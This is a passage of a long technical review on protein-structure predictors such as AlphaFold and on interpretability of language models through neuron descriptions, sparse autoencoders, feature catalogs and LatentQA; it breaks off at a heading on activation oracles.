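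All three explanations are compatible with the idea that a predictor inherits the gaps in its catalog only when nothing else fills them. OpenFold coped with folds missing from its training structures because the sequence databases had evidence about those proteins. A new drug has no relatives in any sequence database, and current physics calculations are too approximate to take their place, so the program relies on the nearest structure in the PDB. For BCCIPα, the related sequences may even have made the prediction worse by pointing to the wrong fold. Users can't rely on the confidence scores to identify failures either. In one set of AlphaFold 2 runs on fold-switching proteins, about 30% of all predictions matched neither known shape, compared with nearly 70% of the most confident ones.

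### Collecting the missing structures

OpenBind, the project at the Diamond Light Source synchrotron, aims to fill the gap for drugs directly. Its goal, according to Diamond Light Source's *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium*, is to produce more than 500,000 protein–ligand structures in five years, 20 times as many as scientists have collected in the past 50 years. At full scale, this means about 2,000 new structures a week. Robots soak protein crystals in newly made compounds, often without purifying the compounds first.

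University of Leeds' *OpenBind's First Public Release* (2026) reports that the first release, in May 2026, contained 925 observations of a compound bound in a crystal. These covered 699 compounds, and the release included binding strengths for 601 of them. That is about 0.2% of the goal, though the first phase was mainly for setting up the equipment and procedures.

OpenBind's choice of targets may matter more than the total amount of data. Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026) says the project concentrates on compound series and viral proteins that are underrepresented in existing data or difficult for current programs. Boltz-2's results suggest this is wiser than adding whatever structures laboratories happen to produce.

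Series of similar compounds are useful because small chemical changes can have large effects. Couteiral describes two versions of a drug candidate, one of which is 250 times more potent because it has an extra methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogens). The extra group twists the molecule into a shape that fits the pocket better. Chemists can explain this from the structure, and physics-based programs can reproduce it, but models like AlphaFold fail to predict even the change in position. A network trained on many such pairs might learn what causes these differences.

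Drug companies already have large private collections of this kind, including records of compounds that did not bind, which the PDB lacks. For CASP16, Roche and Idorsia provided 228 complexes as test cases. Škrinjar and colleagues propose that companies train a shared model through federated learning, in which each company trains on its own computers and shares only the changes to the weights. Couteiral thinks the models might learn some physics if they had access to these collections. The collections could fill the gap in drug-like molecules but still leave out how proteins move, which Wych considers the real shortage.

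## 2021 to 2026: what people have learned about folding from the trained networks

AlphaFold 2's trouble with fold-switching proteins suggests that it relies heavily on patterns in its training data. Those patterns could still contain a good deal of information about folding. Since 2021 researchers have looked for that information in the intermediate structures that programs produce, in their confidence scores, and inside the networks themselves.

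### Whether the folding problem is solved

CASP's 2020 press release called AlphaFold 2 a solution to a 50-year-old challenge. Soft Machines' *AI and the problems of protein folding* agrees that AlphaFold has "definitively solved" structure prediction, but describes this as one of at least four problems. The others are the nature of the transition from a loose chain to a folded one, the role of proteins that never fold, and misfolding in diseases such as Alzheimer's.

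Some biophysicists objected more sharply. In *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, an opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022) credit deep learning with predicting structures at or near atomic resolution in seconds, but write that "this is not folding prediction." They argue that the proteins in the PDB have already folded, so patterns from them give a program a "parts list" and let it skip the folding process. Folding@home's *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold’s advance* likewise says that AlphaFold doesn't explain how proteins fold.

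Much of this dispute is about what to call the problem, since AlphaFold 2 predicts only a protein's final shape. The substantive disagreement is about whether a network could predict shapes this well without learning something about the paths proteins take as they fold and the forces that drive them.

Mehta (2026) argues in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* that a program that had only memorized known folds would fail on proteins without close relatives, so AlphaFold 2 must have learned more general patterns. OpenFold's success on withheld folds supports this. But those patterns need not be physical, because a network could learn a reliable rule for turning correlated mutations into distances without learning why residues attract each other.

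### Predicted pathways and measured ones

Most structure predictors reach their answer in many steps, and the structures along the way look like a protein folding. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested whether these steps match how proteins actually fold. They collected 170 proteins whose folding had been studied experimentally. Of these, 90 fold in one step with no detectable intermediate, and the other 80 pass through at least one.

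The team modified seven programs to save their structures as they ran. These included Rosetta, several programs that fit a structure to predicted contacts or distances, and RoseTTAFold, a network that produces structures directly from an alignment. DeepMind provided one series of structures per protein for AlphaFold 2. For each series, the team tracked the contacts between pairs of helices and strands and found when each pair came together fastest. The team counted a series as one-step folding if these moments formed a single cluster, and as folding with an intermediate if they formed several.

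The programs did better than chance, but none did significantly better than a rule that used only the number of residues in the chain. Given a random one-step protein and a random multistep protein, the length rule correctly identifies which is which 74% of the time, and RoseTTAFold, the best of the seven programs, does so about 67% of the time. AlphaFold 2 classified about 61% of proteins correctly, compared with 66% for the length rule.

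The team also compared the timing of folding in each series with measured folding rates for 79 one-step proteins. AlphaFold 2's correlation was weak (0.23) but in the right direction, while some other programs' correlations were in the wrong direction. Chain length again predicted the rates better than the programs did. It also did better than Plaxco, Simons and Baker's measure of how far apart touching residues are along the chain, which makes their well-known finding look less secure.

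For 11 proteins, experiments had shown which parts of the intermediate are folded. Only one of the seven programs, EVfold, predicted these parts better than chance, and only slightly. The team compared AlphaFold 2 with the experiments for nine proteins, and it matched poorly for seven. The two exceptions were the smallest proteins, which have fewer possible intermediates.

This is convincing evidence that the programs' intermediate structures are not folding pathways. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, because a network could have learned about the forces on a chain without using that knowledge in the order a real protein folds. AlphaFold 2 also starts with an alignment, which can reveal contacts across the whole protein at once. Mehta reports that Chang and Perez ran AlphaFold 2 without alignments or templates and found that its successive structures did agree with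 experiments and earlier simulations.

### Ranking structures without an alignment

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) proposed in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximate energy function and needs the alignment only to search among the possible shapes. If so, it should be able to estimate the accuracy of a finished structure without an alignment.

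They gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence and a candidate structure, or decoy, in place of a template. They removed the decoy's own sequence and nearly all of its side chains, so the program had to judge whether the target sequence suited that backbone. AlphaFold 2 then produced its own structure, a pLDDT and a pTM, which is its estimate of the TM-score. Roney and Ovchinnikov combined these into one score:

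score = pLDDT × pTM × TM-score between the decoy and AlphaFold 2's structure

The last factor is there because the program's confidence applies to its own structure, which may differ from the decoy.

They tested 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The rank correlation between this score and a decoy's true accuracy averaged 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for this task, and 0.760 for Rosetta's energy function. AlphaFold 2's own predictions for these proteins, made with neither an alignment nor a template, had an average TM-score of only 0.41, so it could identify good structures that it could not produce itself.

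AlphaFold 2 had probably trained on many of the 133 proteins, so memory might have helped it rank the structures. But the ranking ability is real, because AlphaFold 2 also outperformed every method entered in the equivalent task at CASP14, where the structures were not public when the model's training data ended.

It is less clear whether this amounts to physics. The journal accompanied Roney and Ovchinnikov's paper with a commentary titled "Machine-Learning Model Reveals Protein-Folding Physics", but they claim less in the paper itself. They use "energy" for any function that has its best value near the native structure and generally tracks how likely a shape is. Such a score has no physical units, and a biochemist cannot use it to predict how much heat a protein will withstand. A network could also learn it from the statistics of known structures, which is how Rosetta's designers derived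 part of their own scoring function.

Roney and Ovchinnikov then used the score to search for structures. They linked two copies of AlphaFold 2, one to propose a structure and the other to score it, and repeatedly adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. Compared with running AlphaFold 2 on the sequence alone, this improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins. Other searches got stuck at wrong structures with low scores, much as the older energy-based programs did.

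Later work confirms how much the search depends on related sequences. Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, switched off parts of OpenFold and measured the effect on 154 proteins. When the only attention left in the Evoformer was down the columns of the alignment, the median loss in TM-score was just 0.089.

Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, ran AlphaFold 3 on 400 proteins released after its training cutoff. Without alignments, its average TM-score fell from 0.94 to 0.54. They conclude that AlphaFold 3 works much like an advanced program for recognizing known folds. The result fits Roney and Ovchinnikov's account of the search, but the scoring could have another explanation, because a program that recognizes familiar folds could also rank decoys well.

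Feldman and Skolnick also copied activations from an almost perfect prediction of one protein into AlphaFold 3's runs on unrelated proteins that it had predicted badly. This made the network much more certain about the distances between residues, so its internal certainty can evidently rise without supporting evidence from the protein being predicted.

### Swapping a helix for a hairpin

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, looked for the point at which a network determines a protein's shape. They released an earlier version, *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold*, in February 2026, then extended the work to OpenFold and Boltz-1. All three programs have a long stack of blocks that update a pair table and a sequence representation, which holds a list of numbers for each residue.

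The team studied two simple shapes. One is a pair of helices joined by a turn. The other is a hairpin, two strands that run in opposite directions side by side, also joined by a turn. A typical experiment had three steps:

1. Run the program on a donor protein that contains a hairpin, and save the activations for that region.
2. Run it on a target protein with helices in the matching place, and overwrite the target's activations there with the donor's.
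3. Check whether the final structure has a hairpin in that region.

They also did the reverse, replacing hairpins with helices. In all, they made about 10,000 swaps in 200 target proteins. Replacing both the sequence representation and the pair table in every block gave the target the donor's shape about 40% of the time. They then repeated the roughly 4,000 successful swaps, replacing only the sequence representation or only the pair table, in only one block.

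The sequence representation mattered early. Replacing it worked in up to about 40% of cases at the first block, but the rate fell sharply after the first eight blocks. Replacing the pair table did little until about block 25 and worked best near block 35, where it worked in roughly 20% of cases in the ESMFold experiments. The team saw the same two stages in all three programs.

This is probably because the early blocks copy information about each residue into the pair table. When the team cut off this route in the first ten or so blocks of ESMFold, replacing the sequence representation no longer changed the pair table. After those blocks, the pair table already contains the information, so changing the sequence representation comes too late to affect it.

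Electric charge is part of what the early blocks copy. Opposite charges on facing residues often help hold a hairpin together. To find how the networks represent charge, the team averaged the activations of positively charged residues and those of negatively charged ones, and took the difference:

charge direction = (positive average − negative average) / length of the difference

If each residue had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for positive residues and (1, 1) for negative ones, the direction would be (1, 0). Increasing a residue's first activation would then make the rest of the network process it as more positive.

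The team added this charge direction along one helix and subtracted it along the other, without changing the sequence. In all three programs, this turned some pairs of helices into hairpins, mainly when applied in the early blocks. In ESMFold, giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 Å farther apart. The networks therefore use charge roughly as a chemist would expect, at least for hairpins.

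In the later blocks the pair table becomes a map of distances. If z is the list of numbers in one cell, a simple formula recovers the distance between the two residues:

predicted distance = w · z + b

The team fitted the weights w and the constant b on 400 proteins and tested them on 200 others. In the late blocks, the formula accounted for about 90% of the variation in distance. When the team changed z so that facing residues appeared to be 5.5 Å apart, as they are in a real hairpin, all three programs produced hairpins. Multiplying the pair table by a larger number just before the structure module made the whole protein expand.

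Finally, the team translated pair tables from one program to another with a linear map, which amounts to rotating and rescaling the numbers. Hairpins translated into ESMFold worked in up to about 15% of cases from OpenFold and about 10% from Boltz-1, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own. These results are notable because ESMFold takes a single sequence as input, while the other two take alignments. But all three were trained on PDB structures and have to work out distances to produce coordinates, so some resemblance was likely.

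Lu and colleagues tested only short, local shapes, and most of their swaps failed. The altered proteins had low confidence scores and sometimes overlapping atoms or broken chains. Programs that design sequences for a given backbone found none that would fold into the altered structures. Lu and colleagues also cite a 1999 study suggesting that real hairpins form in stages, with contacts between distant residues guiding the chain before the hydrogen bonds form. The comparison with the network is loose, because its blocks are steps in a calculation and do not correspond to moments in time.

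### Finding a feature and showing that the network uses it

Being able to read a property from a network's activations does not prove that the network uses it. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained simple formulas, called probes, to tell from a residue's activations whether it belongs to a helix, a strand or a loosely structured stretch called coil. They then added the direction each probe had found to the network's activations for 97 other proteins.

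Adding the helix direction raised the share of residues in helices by about 4 percentage points, and adding the coil direction raised the share in coil by about 6. The strand direction identified strands well, but adding it did not create any at any of the 13 layers the team tried. They suspect this is because a strand depends on its neighbor, so the relevant information is in the pair table, which they had not changed. In most of Boltz-1's blocks, information flows from the pair table to the single residues but not back. Lu and colleagues produced hairpins in Boltz-1 by changing the pair table, which supports this explanation.

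The team also found that incomplete labels can make a good probe look bad. They scored the helix probe from 0 to 1 on how completely and how precisely it identified helices. It scored 0.85 against labels computed from full structures, but only 0.41 against those in Swiss-Prot, a database whose labels mainly cover what experimenters have studied. About 90% of its apparent mistakes were real helices that Swiss-Prot had not labeled.

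Probes need labels, so they can find only what biologists already know to look for. Sparse autoencoders need no labels and could in principle find features that nobody has named. But where labels existed, the best single autoencoder feature did worse than a probe, scoring 0.73 against 0.85 for helices and 0.51 against 0.82 for strands. Jedryszek and colleagues therefore recommend autoencoders mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test by other means.

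In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026), Tsui, Talreja and colleagues looked for whole circuits in a small version of ESM2, the protein language model that ESMFold uses. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, with only a few features active at a time. It kept 89% of ESM2's performance at recognizing protein families and 82% at predicting how mutations affect function. Circuits with less than 1% of the features still kept 79% and 74%.

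One of these features responds to the sequence histidine-arginine-aspartate in kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Biochemists already knew that this sequence is part of the kinases' catalytic machinery. The team also used the circuits to design protein variants, and in 71% of comparisons their designs scored better than those from the other methods they tried. Those scores came from another neural network, so the result still needs a laboratory test.

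### Weakening AlphaFold 2's weights

Mehta, an independent researcher, altered AlphaFold 2's weights instead of its activations. The method replaces each table of weights W in the first few Evoformer blocks with a weaker, slightly blurred copy:

new W = λ × (blurred W)

At the main setting, λ was 0.75 and the blurring was very light, so the method did little more than reduce every weight by a quarter. Mehta also used smaller alignments than usual, which made the predictions depend more on the weights.

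The main test was ubiquitin, a protein of 76 residues that researchers have studied for decades. Weakening 4 to 20 blocks left the predicted structure within 1 Å of the real one, and weakening more broke up the predicted structure. Mehta compared the order in which groups of contacts broke with the order of their stability in experiments. Of 192 combinations of λ and blurring, 84 were informative because all three groups broke, and did so at different points or nearly so. In all 84, the group that is weakest in experiments broke first. The group at the protein's folding nucleus lasted longest in 67 and tied for longest in 17.

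Random changes of the same size did not produce this orderly result. They broke the protein chain in 80% of runs, compared with 18% for Mehta's method, which usually just stretched a single bond. The order therefore depends on what the network has learned and is not a general effect of damaging it.

The network may still have learned a fact about the archive. Flexible parts of a protein vary from one PDB structure to another, and AlphaFold 2 trained on those structures and learned to estimate its own errors. The order also matches the stability of ubiquitin's parts, not the sequence in which they fold. Mehta cautions that each structure is a separate prediction, not a step in a pathway. At light settings, the residues that shifted most in the predictions were mostly those that move most in physical simulations, but the shifts were about 18 times too small.

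The method worked less well on two harder proteins. KaiB, a protein from the circadian clock of certain bacteria, switches between two folds, and AlphaFold 2 normally predicts only one. None of 71,775 altered predictions had the other fold. For α-synuclein, a disordered protein involved in Parkinson's disease, five separately trained versions of AlphaFold 2 gave five different results. A more useful test would be to predict the order of stability in a protein that nobody has measured, then check the prediction in the laboratory.

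### Known chemistry and new shapes

Most of the biology these studies found in the networks was already known. Chemists knew that opposite charges stabilize hairpins, and experimenters had measured which parts of ubiquitin are weakest. Known answers are useful for checking a method, but they are also the easiest to look for. None of these studies found a principle of folding in a network that experimenters then confirmed. The review *Navigating the landscape of protein folding and proteostasis* still describes new principles as something researchers "might extract" as they interpret the models better.

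The new findings are mainly about the networks. Before this work, nobody knew in which blocks ESMFold settles on a hairpin, or that a pair table from one program would work in another. Such findings could help developers trace a wrong prediction to its source. Lu and colleagues also suggest changing the charge representation to predict how a protein responds to acidity, which alters the charge on some residues. The influenza virus, for example, infects cells using a protein that changes shape in acid.

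Biologists have learned more from the predictions themselves. AlphaFold 2 gave them accurate structures for about two-thirds of human proteins, Laurents reports in *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. *The Encyclopedia of Domains*, which classifies the structures in the AlphaFold Database, lists about 7,000 new folds, according to *Piecing Together the History of Protein Folds From a Fragmented Evolutionary Record*. Classifications of experimental structures contain at most about 7,000 folds, so the predictions may have doubled the number known.

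The exact number depends on how folds are separated from one another, and classifications of experimental structures range from 3,950 to 6,573 groups. Experimenters will have to confirm the new folds, but OpenFold's accuracy on folds missing from its training data makes it plausible that many are real. They give biologists far more material for studying how new folds evolve, which remains an open question.

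## 2023 to 2026: catalogs of the parts of neural networks

Biologists who look inside AlphaFold 2 already have names for helices, charges and contacts, so they know what to search for. Researchers have no comparable list for a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI tried to make such a list by having one language model describe the parts of another.

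### Describing neurons automatically

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The procedure for each neuron has three steps:

1. Run GPT-2 on tens of thousands of short excerpts and record the neuron's activation on each token, which is a word or part of a word. Show GPT-4 excerpts on which the neuron is strongly active, and ask for a short description of what activates it.
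2. Give GPT-4 only the description and some excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted activations, s, and the real ones, a. This is the description's score:

score = Σ(a − mean a)(s − mean s) / √[Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(s − mean s)²]

Suppose that GPT-4 has described a neuron as "names of rivers":

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
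|---|---|---|
| They | 0 | 0 |
| crossed | 2 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| Danube | 8 | 10 |
| yesterday | 0 | 0 |

Both columns have a mean of 2, and the score is 60 / √(48 × 80), or 0.97. If we add a second excerpt of five tokens, in which the neuron reaches 8 on "Monday" and stays at 0 on the rest, the score over all ten tokens falls to 0.65, because the predictions for that excerpt are all 0. GPT-4 could not have included Mondays in its description if it had seen only excerpts about rivers.

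OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. This is partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Even a good description covers only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that is active on periods might signal that a capital letter comes next, or it might help count sentences.

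### Sparse autoencoders

One explanation for these mixed neurons is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own direction in the activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used one on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. For a list of activations x, it calculates

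fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)
x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The first line gives the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features on any one token. The second line rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts e, c, d and b to minimize the average of

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. It includes the length |dᵢ| because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

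Suppose x = (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains the unit-length directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favors the single feature.

Later versions control sparsity more directly. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) bases its penalty on how many features are active, not on how strong they are. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, keeps only the 50 or 100 strongest features on each token. In both cases the researchers decide roughly how many parts each activation should have.

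The resulting features are usually easier to describe than neurons. Templeton and colleagues found one that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature is active on many kinds of programming error, and forcing it on made the model report errors in correct code. Few features closely matched a single neuron. In a random sample, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

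### Labeling millions of features

An autoencoder produces features without descriptions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted OpenAI's procedure to generate the descriptions cheaply. They ran the model being studied on 10 million tokens. For each feature, they then showed 40 short excerpts that activate it to Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model.

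They also simplified the scoring. A typical feature is active in fewer than one excerpt in 10,000, so whether it is active matters more than how strongly. In their detection test, a model reads the description and tries to pick out the excerpts that activate the feature. In a second test, called fuzzing, it judges whether the right tokens are marked. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for OpenAI's method and 0.59 for detection.

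By their estimates, describing a million features costs $200, and checking the descriptions by detection costs about $5,900. Checking them with the cheaper form of OpenAI's method, using the same scoring model, costs about $36,000. Most of the PDB's cost was measurement, but here the main expense after training the autoencoder is checking the descriptions.

### From one layer to whole families of models

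Anthropic's three dictionaries covered only the middle layer of one model. Two months later, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of autoencoders for the layers of its Gemma 2 models. Building them took about 15% of the computing used to train the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations (Google DeepMind, 2024). Other groups then built similar sets for the Llama and Qwen families.

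| Catalog | Date | Subject models | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dictionaries | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Llama Scope | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, every layer | About 21 million |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 in five sizes, every layer | Over 300 million |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen models, every layer | About 37 million |

The last three totals are sums over the published lists of autoencoders, and they overstate the variety. Gemma Scope 2, for example, has several autoencoders of different sizes and sparsity levels for the same activations. Its total leaves out transcoders (related networks that imitate part of a layer's computation) and the versions for chat models.

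Google DeepMind calls *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) the largest release of its kind by an AI lab, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights.

Researchers can now study much larger models. In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire described an autoencoder for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that ten machines with eight graphics processors each can record activations on 3 billion tokens in six hours. The compressed data took up 33 terabytes.

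People can browse many of these features on Neuronpedia, a free website where each feature has a page with its description and the excerpts that activate it most. Visitors can search by description through more than 50 million entries, which would take one person about 400 years of full-time work to read at one minute each. They can also type in a sentence and see which features it activates.

### Whether a catalog can be complete

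A catalog of neurons can be complete, because GPT-2 has 307,200 of the kind OpenAI described, but a catalog of features has no fixed size. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. A feature for bridges might become separate features for suspension bridges, railway bridges and the Golden Gate. Neither dictionary is wrong. Biologists can likewise sort the same proteins into a few classes or more than a thousand topologies.

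Larger dictionaries also contain features that smaller ones miss. Rare concepts are the hardest to capture. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that a dictionary needs about a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Anthropic's largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, because 65% of its 34 million features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

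Better training can largely eliminate dead features, and *Qwen-Scope* reports a negligible number in almost all its dictionaries. But the count also depends on the text used for testing. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one Gemma Scope dictionary did not activate on 10 million tokens of web text. The figure fell to 5% when they used longer passages, and to 1% on text more like the dictionary's training data.

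Other gaps are harder to see. Anthropic's dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% outside the catalog. A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that a specific feature covers, which researchers call feature absorption. For example, a dictionary's feature for rivers might not activate on "Danube" because the Danube has its own feature, and the river entry would not show this exception. DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with a method that reduces feature absorption, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

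Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and others rare, as in real models. They then trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, each with room for 3,200 features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were the most frequent ones.

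The test was demanding because it packed 3,200 directions into lists of 100 numbers. When every direction was equally common, the most successful type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, so the method can work in principle. The test still shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong parts. It also suggests that catalogs are weakest on rare concepts, as OpenFold was on rare structural elements early in training.

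Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, with some components restricted. In one version, the features' directions were random and stayed fixed. In another, they could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. In a third, the weights that determine when each feature is active were random. The restricted versions did almost as well as normal ones:

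| Measure | Normal | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognizing known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training could still adjust the other components of the restricted autoencoders, so they were not meaningless. But if dictionaries tied to random directions score this well, many different dictionaries can probably describe the same activations about equally well. Korznikov and colleagues also cite earlier findings that autoencoders are highly sensitive to their random starting values. Two laboratories that train autoencoders on the same layer may therefore get substantially different lists of features.

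### How reliable the descriptions are

In the test above, descriptions of features in the partly random dictionaries were nearly as accurate as descriptions of features in normal ones. An accurate description therefore helps someone predict when a feature is active, but it is weak evidence that the feature is a real unit of the model's computation. Tests of a feature's effects may be more informative. Paulo and colleagues changed features and checked whether their descriptions predicted how the model's output would change. Features from a trained autoencoder scored higher on this test than features from a completely untrained one, but the researchers did not test partly random autoencoders.

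The choice of excerpts also affects the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues found that a describing model given only the strongest examples writes a precise description that misses the weaker ones, while a wider range of examples can make the description too vague. Some features are hard to describe by their inputs. For example, one feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple theme.

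In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), AI agents proposed competing descriptions of features and tested them on new prompts, which gave better results than a single attempt. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free text with a structured language. Its descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent. In user studies they helped people understand what features do, which is direct evidence that the form of an entry matters to human readers.

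A stricter test is to make something new from a description and see whether the neuron responds. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, using a network trained to imitate neurons in the visual system of monkeys. An AI model described the images that most excited each neuron, and another generated new images from the description. For 96% of 205 neurons in visual area V4, the new images produced a stronger predicted response than 95% of natural images did. The test still has to be repeated on living animals.

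Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, tried something similar with versions of ESM2. They described every neuron, then raised the activity of those whose descriptions mentioned zinc fingers, small structures that hold a zinc atom. Of 100 protein sequences they generated, one had the complete zinc-finger pattern, and their stability estimate suggested it would not fold. Steering toward simpler properties, such as molecular weight, worked better. The descriptions evidently contained some real information, but not enough to design a working protein.

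Even comparing dictionaries is difficult. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests of quality in SAEBench, the standard set of such tests. Two of them gave some autoencoders worse scores the longer they trained. Chanin also trained four similar types of autoencoder from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the types, and four of those just measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. On several other measures, a different type scored best from each starting point.

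### What people have gained from the catalogs

Some of the clearest benefits come from biology. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a feature in a small version of ESM2 that is active on the Nudix box, a sequence pattern found in certain enzymes. The feature was also strongly active on a protein that Swiss-Prot had not labeled as having the pattern. The protein's structure and another database confirmed that the label was missing. Features of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, similarly pointed to unlabeled stretches of bacterial genomes that contain genes typical of viruses. In both cases, the features led researchers to examples of known patterns that curators had missed.

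Ready-made dictionaries also let other scientists skip training their own. For example, *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses one from Gemma Scope to study how the brain responds to language. The dictionary replaces 2,304 unlabeled numbers per token with about 16,400 features, few of which are active at once.

AI developers use features to diagnose and correct their models. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features active during the answer, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. They also used features to detect toxic text, find redundant test questions and discourage unwanted language switching during training. The Chinese feature was useful, but the example doesn't show that a dictionary was necessary. Someone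 could also look for a "Chinese" direction by comparing average activations on Chinese and English text, the method Lu and colleagues used for electric charge.

Autoencoders have often done worse than such simple methods. AxBench, a steering test from Stanford's language-processing group that Neuronpedia hosts, is subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders." Steering means changing a model's behavior through its activations. Korznikov and colleagues cite AxBench and another 2025 study as evidence that autoencoders underperform on practical tasks, and they cite other work showing that autoencoders generalize poorly. Probes also did better than single autoencoder features in Boltz-1.

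Supporters have responded in different ways. Chanin accepts that the comparisons are a reason to build better autoencoders but argues that the field first needs better tests, because noisy tests can hide real improvements. The Qwen team thinks researchers have spent too much effort on inspecting and labeling features and too little on using them to improve models. DeepMind continued to invest in dictionaries, but McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less excited about basic research on new types of autoencoder than about using existing ones to debug strange behavior. They still list as an open problem whether autoencoders can be compared with simple baselines on practical tasks, and how well they perform.

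The comparisons are fair when someone already knows which concept to look for and has labeled examples of it. In that case, a probe takes fewer resources and is usually more accurate. The comparisons are less informative about searches for the unexpected. Catalogs plausibly have an advantage there, but the evidence is mostly individual finds, such as the unlabeled Nudix box. A better test would give two similar teams the same time and money, one using a catalog and the other using other methods, and count the real problems each finds in a model.

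## 2024 to 2026: tools trained to read activations

A catalog entry describes one feature or neuron, so someone still has to combine many entries to work out what a model is doing with a particular input. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to do this directly. These interpretability assistants take a subject model's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. The comparison with AlphaFold 2 and the PDB depends on whether the assistants learn from catalogs.

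### LatentQA

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. They trained an existing language model further on a smaller, specialized dataset to do this. The method resembles training a model to answer questions about images, with activations in place of the images.

The main difficulty was finding correct answers to train on, because nobody can look up what an activation represents. Pan and colleagues got around this by controlling the subject model's instructions:

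1. They gave the subject model an instruction, such as to adopt a certain personality, along with a conversation.
2. They recorded its activations on part of this text.
3. A language model wrote questions and answers about the instruction. One question was "What is the assistant's tone?"
4. They trained the assistant to give these answers from the activations.

The dataset had 16,732 items about the subject model's goals, the roles it played and information in its text. The conference version of *LatentQA* calls this data "pseudo-labeled". The term is accurate because the answers come from the instruction, not from measuring what the activations contain.

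### Activation Oracles

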